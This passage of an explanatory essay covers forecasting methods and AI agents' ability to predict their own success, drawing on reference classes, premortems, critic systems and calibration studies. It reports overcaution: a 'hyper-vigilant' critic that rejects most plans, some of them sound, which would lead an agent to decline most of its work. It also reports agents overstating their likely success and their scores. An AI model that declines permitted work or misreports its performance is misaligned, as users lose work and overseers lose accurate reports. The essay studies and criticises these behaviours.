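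Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises both for theories that define probability as a frequency and for their main rivals, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, Smith has one probability of reaching sixty-one given his age and nationality and another given his illness as well, but none that is independent of such information. The notation for feasibility judgments, P(agent succeeds on t | I), already has this conditional form. Hájek's answer removes the question of which probability is the real one, but a forecaster still has to decide which information to condition on.

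If a reference class includes only past cases that match the new one on every feature affecting the outcome, few or no cases will qualify. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers, identified six properties that make projects similar, and then tested classes on 52 real projects. Even if each property had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, more than the number of projects.

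People can also choose a class to support the answer they want, and the phrase "outside view" makes this easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, complained in a 2021 essay that people had stretched the term to cover many different practices, such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to majority opinion, and distrusting conclusions that sound strange. He proposed dropping the term and naming the specific practice instead. Tests of forecasts based on counting past outcomes are not evidence that the other practices work. Developers need similar care when they write instructions for agents, because "Take the outside view" could lead a model to count the failures in its record or merely to sound more cautious.

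### Applying the method to an agent's record

OpenAI published success rates for its own coding agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Between August 1 and October 18, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A three-hour job writing such code therefore belongs to two classes, with success rates of 46% and 25%.

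These rates depend on what OpenAI counts. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, restated the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded with a person's help. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For that report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could raise or lower the rate. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed between March, when the two-to-four-hour rate was 23%, and October. An agent that uses such a rate as its base rate needs to check whether those researchers would have delegated its task.

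Suppose an agent is about to start that three-hour job and its own record contains eight similar jobs, two of which succeeded. Its narrow class gives 25%, but with only eight cases a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 59%. The broad class of 46% comes from many more tasks, most of them unlike this one. Statisticians combine the two with a method called shrinkage, which pulls the narrow rate towards the broad one:

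p = (m × p₀ + s) / (m + n)

Here p₀ is the broad success rate, s is the number of successes in the narrow class, n is the number of attempts in it, and m is the number of cases the broad rate counts for. If the agent treats the 46% broad rate as equivalent to ten cases, it adds 4.6 successes to the two it recorded in eight attempts, and the estimate is (4.6 + 2) / (10 + 8) = 6.6/18, or about 37%.

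This is the film studio's formula with the narrow rate in place of the studio's guess and n / (n + m) in place of r. With n = 8 and m = 10, r is 0.44, and 46 + 0.44 × (25 − 46) again gives about 37%. As the agent adds jobs to its record, r rises towards 1 and the broad rate matters less.

| Cases the 46% counts for (m) | Estimate after 2 successes in 8 | Estimate after 20 successes in 80 |
|---|---|---|
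| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | 26% |
| 10 | 37% | 27% |
| 50 | 43% | 33% |

The more success rates differ between kinds of work, the less useful the broad average is for predicting any one kind, and the smaller m should be. If all kinds had nearly the same rate, the agent's two successes in eight would probably be bad luck and m should be large. In the usual statistical model, m = 10 implies that the rates of different kinds of work typically lie about 15 percentage points from the average. Rates of 79% and 25% suggest a wider spread and so a smaller m, but two contrasting examples may well come from the ends of the range and exaggerate the spread. An agent with records of many kinds of work could estimate the spread from its own data.

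The choice of broad class can matter more than the choice of m. If the agent starts from OpenAI's 25% for serving code, the same formula gives (2.5 + 2) / 18, which is 25%. Suppose a failure loses half as much as a success gains, so the job is worth starting when the probability of success exceeds one third. The agent then starts the job if it uses the 46% class but not the 25% class. The 25% class is the better choice here because it covers the same kind of work, unless its jobs were much longer than three hours.

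The agent should see counts of past outcomes as well as the logs, because a vivid case can outweigh a statistic. *The outside view* describes an experiment in which people chose between treatments for an invented disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient who did well, 90% of participants chose it, but only 39% did when the patient in the story did badly. For a treatment with a 30% success rate, the figures were 78% and 7%. A long log of one disastrous migration resembles the stories about patients who did badly, though the experiment tested people, and language models may react differently.

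An agent may also have good reason to depart from the base rate, for example if its new plan removes the cause of earlier failures. Flyvbjerg allows planners a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than those who planned the projects in the reference class. Arup applied a similar test to the Edinburgh tram. Official guidance permitted a smaller uplift if a promoter could show better control of risks, but Arup found that the tram's promoter had not done the advanced risk analysis that might have justified one. The migration agent's intention to convert in batches would likewise not be enough without evidence such as a successful trial on a copy of the database.

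## Does imagining failure in advance work without a record of real failures?

Reference-class forecasting needs the outcomes of similar finished projects, which a planner attempting something new may not have. A premortem needs only a plan, because the planners assume that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein set out the method for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

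The session begins once the team knows the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends the next few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein particularly wants the reasons people would normally leave out for fear of seeming impolite. In a session at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. The team members then take turns reading out one new reason each, starting with the project manager, until the leader has a full list. Afterwards the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

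Klein thinks premortems work because they make honesty easier. In an ordinary review, anyone who says what might go wrong is casting doubt on a project that colleagues care about. In a premortem, participants are told to assume the project has failed, so explaining the failure is their task. Klein describes a project to supply new algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. One team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would not fit easily on the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, an executive noticed that the team would have too little time to prepare its business case for an upcoming company review, a problem nobody had raised in a 90-minute meeting.

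In both stories somebody on the team already knew about the problem, so the exercise drew on a kind of failure record scattered across several people's memories. A single AI agent doesn't have to worry about offending colleagues, so it probably gains less from the exercise. It can still draw on general knowledge, because language models learn from text that includes many accounts of failed projects. A model asked why a database migration failed will probably mention locked tables and full disks without access to any company's logs. But its training can't supply the fact that this company's tables have locked in two of ten attempts.

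### Where the 30% comes from

Klein cites only one paper, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They studied prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for future outcomes by 30%.

Collins, in *The premortem*, reports that the original research found less than Klein's sentence claims. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence. A person who would have listed ten reasons lists thirteen, and the extra three may be the most far-fetched.

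A later textbook from Saylor Academy departs further from the 1989 finding by crediting the 30% to imagining what could go wrong with a decision. That is closer to what the comparison group did, since they also thought about something that might happen, whereas treating the outcome as certain produced the longer lists.

The number of reasons listed is an even weaker measure for an AI agent, because a language model asked for fifty reasons will usually give fifty.

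### Confidence, lists of risks and forecasts

Researchers have more often tested whether a premortem lowers confidence. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared it with other ways of reviewing a plan. According to Collins's summary, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. A premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group when the students went on to propose solutions.

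In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students reviewed a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving its members five days to change their email passwords. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Each student rated the plan's chances of success from 0 to 100 before and after. Confidence fell significantly more among those who imagined failure than in the other groups, while imagining success made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people working alone lowered their ratings about as much as people working in groups. This is mildly encouraging for a single agent, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference between working alone and working in groups.

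Most planners are too optimistic, so lowering their confidence will often make it more accurate. But psychologists have found that people who explain how a hypothetical event came about then judge it more likely. If this effect explains why a premortem lowers confidence, a premortem will lower it as much for a sound plan as for a bad one. The same effect should have made the students who imagined success more confident. Their confidence did not rise significantly, but with 53 people in three groups, a small rise would be easy to miss.

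Neither experiment can show whether a premortem helps people tell sound plans from bad ones, because each used only one plan. Researchers would need to run premortems on many plans and check whether confidence falls further for the plans that later fail. Keysor and colleagues left the effects on forecasts for future studies. The bug hunt that Kaddour and colleagues tried with AI agents is a rough parallel. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by almost the same amount for code that worked and code that did not.

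A premortem also leaves out half of what a risk judgment needs. The probability that a plan will fail from a particular cause c is

P(failure from c) = P(failure) × P(c | failure).

Planners who assume failure skip the first factor, the chance that the plan fails, and consider only the second, the chance that a particular cause is responsible if it does. In the migration example, four of the ten earlier attempts failed and locked tables caused two of the four, so the estimated risk from locks is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A planner with no record might correctly imagine that locks cause half of all failed migrations. But if only one migration in twenty fails, the risk from locks is 2.5%, which may not justify changing the plan. A count of past outcomes provides the missing factor, and a premortem can suggest causes that have not yet appeared in the record.

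Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, tested whether premortems are better than brainstorming for finding such unfamiliar causes. It defines a "black swan" as a risk that is unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in random teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a historical case, so a panel of senior academics could check which teams named the risks that the original planners had missed and that later materialised. The premortem teams did better at naming these risks. They also listed more risks that the panel, which did not know which technique each team had used, rated as both creative and plausible.

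A comparison with a real project is much better evidence than a longer list or a lower rating, but this was only one project, and 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams. A team that names more risks is also more likely to include the right ones. The panel judged whether risks were plausible, which doesn't test how well the teams could estimate the probability of each risk.

Organisations that use premortems also tend to judge them by the risks they identify. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. It credited the technique with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. Comparing those premortems with what later happened on the projects could provide a harder test, by showing how many of the listed risks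 came true and how many problems arose that nobody had listed.

A team that foresees many ways to fail may still barely change its plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held a premortem early in a year-long project. On average, the teams thought of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many worried that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet few scaled their designs back. Kahneman, who admired the technique, guessed in a remark quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) that a premortem would not usually make people abandon a plan they were about to adopt, but would probably lead to small, useful changes. Such changes may well justify an hour's meeting, but they would hardly have saved his own curriculum project.

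### An AI critic with a list of known mistakes

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built something close to a premortem for AI agents and tested it with and without lessons from earlier failures. After the agent writes a plan, a separate critic running on the same language model reviews it before the agent takes any further action. The critic receives the task, the plan, the available tools, a summary of what the agent has done so far and a list of common planning errors. It returns a pass or a fail, with instructions to name at most two errors, and only ones that would ruin the task. If the critic fails the plan, it rewrites the plan using examples of earlier attempts that made or avoided the same error.

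Many earlier agents, including Reflexion, reflect only after something has gone wrong. Devil's Advocate, a 2024 forerunner of PreFlect, used "anticipatory reflection". It prepares backup moves in advance and switches to one if its first choice fails. Wang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it looks ahead one step at a time, whereas their critic examines the whole plan.

Wang and colleagues compiled the list of errors by running their base agent three times on each of 100 questions that require several facts to answer. They kept the 32 questions on which some runs succeeded and others failed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the runs and wrote 68 diagnoses of why their outcomes differed, and a language model merged these into four types of error. The researchers removed one type, bad search queries, because plans are seldom that detailed. The remaining three were failing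 to check an answer against every condition in the question, persisting with an unsuitable tool, and relying on summaries or search snippets without checking the source.

In one question, the agent had to name the character that a supporting actor from *Sleepy Hollow* played in the final six Harry Potter films. In one run, it chose Richard Griffiths, who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* and the Harry Potter series but not in all six of the final films. In the other two runs, it found Michael Gambon, who met every condition. Comparing runs on the same question is a sensible way to look for causes, because differences in difficulty can't explain why one run failed. Some differences between runs will still be due to luck, and a model writing a diagnosis could mistake them for causes.

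The main test used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Its tasks come in three levels of difficulty, of which Level 3 is the hardest. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with versions from which they had removed either the list of errors or replanning, the agent's ability to ask for a new plan when it gets stuck. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the percentages they report correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

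| Version | Level 1 (53 tasks) | Level 2 (86 tasks) | Level 3 (26 tasks) | All 165 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 30 | 41 | 5 | 76 (46.06%) |
| Critic and replanning, no error list | 31 | 46 | 6 | 83 (50.30%) |
| Critic and error list, no replanning | 29 | 47 | 9 | 85 (51.52%) |
| Full system | 38 | 48 | 10 | 96 (58.18%) |

The full system solved 20 more tasks than the base agent and cost about 18% more ($54.48 against $46.31). Agents that reflected only after acting, using Reflexion or a similar method called Self-Refine, solved 82. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number of tasks solved rose from 83 to 98, and when Wang and colleagues added the system to OWL, a different agent design, it rose from 83 to 100. These results make it fairly clear that the system as a whole helps, at least with models from 2025.

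### How much of the gain comes from past failures?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the list of errors is essential, because without it the score with GPT-4.1 fell from 58.18% to 50.30%. They point especially to Level 3, where it fell from 38.46% to 23.08%. That level has only 26 tasks, so the drop is from ten solved tasks to six. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system solved one more Level 3 task than the base agent and tied with Reflexion. Across all levels, GPT-4.1 solved thirteen more tasks with the list than without it, and seven of those came from Level 1, the easiest level.

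Even the overall difference of thirteen tasks is uncertain. Treating the two versions' tasks as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −3 to +19 percentage points. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but its precision would depend on how often each version solved a task that the other failed. Each version also attempted each task only once. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with the base agent again using a second model and a second design, but they removed the error list only once.

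The version without the list could also replan when it got stuck, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imagining failure either. It solved seven more tasks than the base agent, but replanning may have contributed as much to that gain as the critic did. Wang and colleagues did not test replanning alone.

Even if the list really did add about thirteen tasks, it was a very small record. It gave the critic the same three types of error for every task, with no retrieval of similar attempts and no count of how often anything had failed. An experienced developer could have written "check the answer against every condition" without studying any trajectories, and a list written that way might have done just as well. Testing the critic with such a list would have separated the value of past failures from the value of any good checklist.

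Part of the list would be hard to imagine without a record. In the earlier runs, Wikipedia blocked requests from the agent's web page tool, and the agent often kept trying, although its file-reading tool could open the same pages. A critic with no record might guess that some website would block the agent, but would have little reason to expect a file reader to work. The GAIA tests used the same kinds of tool, so this lesson applied directly. Choosing an unsuitable tool accounted for about a third of the errors that the critic found with GPT-4.1. Nearly two thirds were unchecked conditions, which a developer could easily have predicted, and the remaining type of error was rare.

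The results are also weaker evidence about judgment before starting than the system's name suggests, because the critic reviews new plans made mid-task as well as the first one. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a symbol on the defunct website of a woman named Eva Draconis. The agent spent 14 steps on dead links and irrelevant results before asking for a new plan. It then proposed to fetch an image of the site's banner from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The critic objected that the agent's tools could not retrieve the image that way and suggested reading the archived page's source code, which led to the answer. The critic's foresight about the second plan was useful, but it came after the first plan had failed, and the critic had a summary of those 14 steps to work from.

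The version without replanning is closer to a review before commitment. It solved 85 of 165 tasks, compared with 76 for the base agent, but solved one fewer on Level 1. The overall gain would be useful if it is real, but one attempt per task is too few to be sure of a difference this small.

### A critic that rejects most plans

With GPT-4.1, the critic reported a serious error in 74.44% of the updated plans it examined. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the plans were seriously flawed. But the critic may have reported errors too readily, since it was instructed to be "hyper-vigilant".

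The base agent's results can be used to estimate how many of the critic's rejections were unnecessary. Without a critic, the agent failed about 54% of the tasks, while the critic rejected 74.44% of plans. If plans left alone would have failed at the same rate as tasks, then out of every 100 plans, the critic rejected about 74, of which at most 54 were going to fail. It would therefore have rejected at least 20 of the 46 sound plans. This estimate is rough because the 74.44% refers to plans, not tasks, and a struggling agent writes more plans.

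Rejecting a sound plan may not matter much if the rewritten version is just as good, although needless changes can do harm. It matters more if a developer uses the critic's verdict to judge whether tasks are feasible and has the agent decline those whose plans the critic rejects. Such an agent would turn down most of its work. To find out whether the verdict predicts failure, researchers would have to run some rejected plans unchanged and compare their failure rate with that of approved plans.

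## Do AI agents know what they will fail at, and does experience correct them?

PreFlect's critic received no feedback on whether the plans it rejected would have worked. Agents that forecast their own success usually lack such feedback too. They tend to give higher probabilities to the tasks they go on to complete, but most of their probabilities are far too high. When agents do see their past results, they often become more cautious without getting much better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

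### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the newest from late 2025. In their first experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python problems and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Each model also attempted the problems separately, so the researchers could compare its estimates with its results.

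Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve, though most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models did not reliably make better predictions. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and tended to rank problems better, as measured by AUROC. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

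Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning, the text that many recent models generate before they answer. Otherwise, a model might solve a short problem in full and then report the result as a forecast. But this removed reasoning that such models would normally do before a real task.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues next offered the models paid programming contracts, again with hidden reasoning off. In each trial, a model received nine contracts, one after another. For each, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned $1 if the code passed every test or lost $1 if it didn't. The earlier offers and its decisions, code and results stayed in its input. If it declined, it never learned whether it would have succeeded.

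The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could do half of them. They took 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used them to build all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of feasible and infeasible contracts, with one sequence per trial. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the problems that didn't fit this pattern. A model that accepted everything, or declined everything, would break even on average. One with perfect judgment would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

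Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective with experience. By the fifth contract its acceptance rate had fallen to about half, and its profits rose. But its average forecast fell only a little, and its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, so its average profit stayed close to zero even though its AUROC rose slightly.

The other models varied just as much. Profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. AUROC improved slightly for most models but fell for several of the smaller ones. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

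A model can earn more without ranking contracts any better, as an invented example with six contracts shows. The model accepts any contract with a forecast above 0.80. After a few failures, it lowers every forecast by 0.07.

| Contract | Can the model do it? | Forecast at first | Forecast after some failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| C | yes | 0.83 | 0.76 |
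| D | no | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| E | no | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| F | no | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average forecast | | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Contracts accepted | | 6 | 3 |
| Profit | | $0 | $1 |
| AUROC | | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The average forecast is still far above the true rate of 0.50. But the forecasts were bunched just above the cutoff, so a small drop halves the number of contracts the model accepts.

Caution alone doesn't explain the profit. When half the contracts are feasible, the expected profit per contract is

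½(a − b),

where a is the share of feasible contracts that the model accepts and b is the share of infeasible ones. In the example, a falls from 1 to 2/3 and b from 1 to 1/3, so the profit rises from nothing to about 17 cents per contract. A model that couldn't tell contracts apart would have a = b and would break even however many it declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already tell them apart to some extent, but it benefited only once it stopped accepting so many.

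The models' decisions generally followed from their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues correctly predicted nearly all of each model's choices by assuming that it accepted a contract when its forecast chance of success exceeded a cutoff, which could vary with how much money the model had won or lost so far. The models were also averse to risk, so their cutoffs tended to be higher than the 50% that would maximise expected profit. Without that aversion, their inflated forecasts would have led them to accept even more contracts they couldn't complete.

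It is less clear how much of the new caution came from seeing results. The instructions told the models that failing an accepted contract showed overconfidence and that they should be "more judicious in the future". A message after every contract also reminded them to reflect. No comparison group received this coaching without the results. GPT-4.1 received both and hardly changed, so the coaching alone was not enough to make every model cautious.

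When an agent chooses which tasks to accept, its record also becomes a misleading base rate. In the example, the cautious model succeeded on two-thirds of the contracts it accepted, though it can do only half of all the contracts.

### Are the models of 2026 any better?

Nobody appears to have repeated the contract experiment with models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether newer models learn more from their losses. In tests that gave newer models no record, their forecasts were still mostly too high.

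*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems, repairs code or processes data by typing commands. GLM-5.2 is a large model, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model forecast its success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged these forecasts. They estimated the model's true chance of success from 32 attempts at each task, which is much more reliable than a single run.

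All three models were overconfident, and the small models were the worst. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B did give low forecasts for some tasks that were beyond it. On one of these, it forecast 18% and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. On a harder set of tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

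A stronger model made a larger error on much harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled nine.

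The model's ranking was still useful. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). Its AUROC was 0.71, but this is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which rested on closely related arguments. Letting the model choose the conjectures probably made its overconfidence look worse, because a forecaster who picks the most promising cases from a long list tends to pick those it has overrated.

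| Model and tasks | Actual success | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score if it had always forecast its actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, terminal tasks | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B, terminal tasks | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, terminal tasks | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 10% | 51 points | 0.35 | 0.09 |

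Each of the four models would have forecast more accurately by giving the overall success rate for every task. Even a simple count of past successes and failures could therefore improve their forecasts, if the past tasks resembled the new ones. The improvement would be very small for GLM-5.2 and large for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.

Switching hidden reasoning back on may not help much either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average. Reasoning had almost no effect on the size of the error, but giving the agents more information reduced it.

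### Confidence during and after the work

An agent that can't judge a task in advance might judge it better once it has started. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four of the ten model set-ups had hidden reasoning turned on. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls on each problem, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after every call.

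All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose over the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, then slowly rose on problems they would fail too. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The set-ups with reasoning did no better than those without.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work instead. A second agent running on the same model, rather than the working agent, read the unfinished attempt and estimated whether it would succeed. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while the actual success rate was 27%. Falling confidence was no more useful than rising confidence, because estimates also fell in successful attempts, and with Claude they fell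 slightly further in those than in failed ones.

Agents were no better at predicting success after the work was finished than before it began. When Kaddour and colleagues' agents could read only the task and the existing code, their AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. When they could also see the finished code change, it was 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but the agents showed no sign of benefiting from the extra information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassured them. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, although the code failed.

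Barkan and colleagues found slightly more support for late forecasts, since four of their ten set-ups ranked problems significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), too, confidence predicted failure well only near the end of long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% but the success rate was 31%. By the time such a signal becomes reliable, the agent has used most of the resources that an earlier warning could have saved.

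Another model's prediction is no substitute for a record of past outcomes. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether an attempt would succeed before any work began. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Some models overestimate their own performance, and others underestimate it. *AgentTime* (2026) compared agents' estimates of their scores on finished programs with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, often by more than 10 points. The agents made these estimates after finishing the work, so Opus 5 may still be overconfident before it starts. If it isn't, always telling it to be more cautious would make its forecasts worse, while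 a record of its past forecasts and results would show whether to raise or lower them.

### Showing a model its past results

Fang and colleagues tried this on single questions, showing each model its confidence and results from an earlier quiz. Their full method also told the model to reason step by step. They report that it cut calibration error by 58% on average across four models, but separate tests of its two parts show that the step-by-step reasoning accounted for most of the reduction.

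| What the model received | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Past results | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Instruction to reason | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning alone produced 80% of the full method's reduction in calibration error, partly because it helped the models answer more questions correctly. On school mathematics problems, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 13% to 82%. A model that is 90% confident becomes much better calibrated if it starts getting most of its answers right, even if it has learned nothing about its limits.

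When Fang and colleagues added past results to reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, calibration error fell from 0.166 to 0.130, and AUROC slipped from 0.692 to 0.677. The models gave more realistic probabilities but did not get better at recognising which answers were wrong. Much the same happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the contract experiment.

This is also to be expected, given the kind of record the models saw. The quiz tested common misconceptions, while the later questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects and mathematics. A model can learn from such a quiz that it is generally overconfident, but not which mathematics problems it will get wrong. In further tests on two models, ten quiz questions often taught this general lesson about as well as fifty, and a hundred made one model's calibration worse on academic questions.

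### A critic that retrieves its own past judgments

More specific records also seem to improve discrimination, at least for small decisions. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a record of past judgments to a critic, which is a separate call to the same language model the agent uses. Before each action, such as clicking a button on a web page, the critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task.

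After the task, a language model reviews the whole trajectory five times and decides by majority vote which actions were productive. The system then stores each action with its context, what happened next, the verdict and the critic's original confidence. When the agent proposes a new action, the system shows the critic the two productive and two unproductive stored cases with the most similar wording. These can show, for example, that the critic once gave 90% confidence to a similar click that was later judged unproductive.

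Zeng and colleagues tested the system with three models on web, phone and command-line tasks. It matched or beat six other methods on calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. They then ran GPT-5.4 on recorded web tasks to find out which parts of the record mattered.

| Past judgments that the critic sees | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
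| None | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| Similar cases, productive only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| Random cases | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Similar cases, productive and unproductive | 0.176 | 0.704 |

Random cases produced 70% of the improvement in calibration but less than a third of the improvement in AUROC. Almost any sample of past judgments can reduce the critic's general overconfidence, but judging a particular action requires similar cases, including failures. With only productive cases, AUROC didn't improve.

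The gain in AUROC, from 0.672 to 0.704, is still small. It made some practical difference in a simulation on the same set of web tasks, where 19% of proposed actions were correct. When the agent set aside the half of its actions in which the critic had least confidence, 29% of the rest were correct, compared with 23% for a critic that reasoned step by step without a record. The critic's probabilities remained poor even with its record. Its Brier score was between 0.169 and 0.294, depending on the model, which is worse than the 0.156 it would have scored by forecasting 19% for every action.

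These results concern single actions, and a critic that recognises a useless click may not be able to judge a whole plan. An agent also collects examples of clicks much faster than examples of long tasks. On the web tasks, the critic's advantage in calibration kept growing over 150 tasks, each adding several actions to the record. A company that moves its database once a year would take far longer to collect that many examples of database moves.

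The verdicts in the record come from a language model and can be wrong. They improved calibration 95% as much as correct labels would have on the web tasks, but only 61% as much on the phone tasks.

### Remembering disagreements about plans

EPC-AW, a system of three cooperating agents, keeps a memory of misjudged plans, but it infers the misjudgments from disagreement over which step to take, rather than from outcomes (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*). A planning agent proposes several next steps. Each of the three agents, which have seen different parts of the work, scores the proposals and predicts how the others would score them, and the system uses these scores to choose a step. If the planner preferred a different step, another agent writes a note on what the planner may have misjudged, and the planner sees that note for the rest of the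 task.

Adding the notes raised the share of correct answers by between 5 and 15 percentage points across four sets of questions. This is evidence that the notes help the planner finish tasks, but the researchers didn't measure whether its forecasts improved. The notes build up within a single task, so the first plan gets no help from them.

### Training confidence on final outcomes

Developers can also use past outcomes to change the model itself. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its probability of eventually completing the task. During training the agent attempts each task six times. The result of an attempt becomes the label for all of its steps, and each stated confidence c earns a reward of

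1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average if it states 20%, and only 0.35 if it states 90%. The reward therefore favours honest probabilities, whereas a reward for success alone gives the agent no reason to state them.

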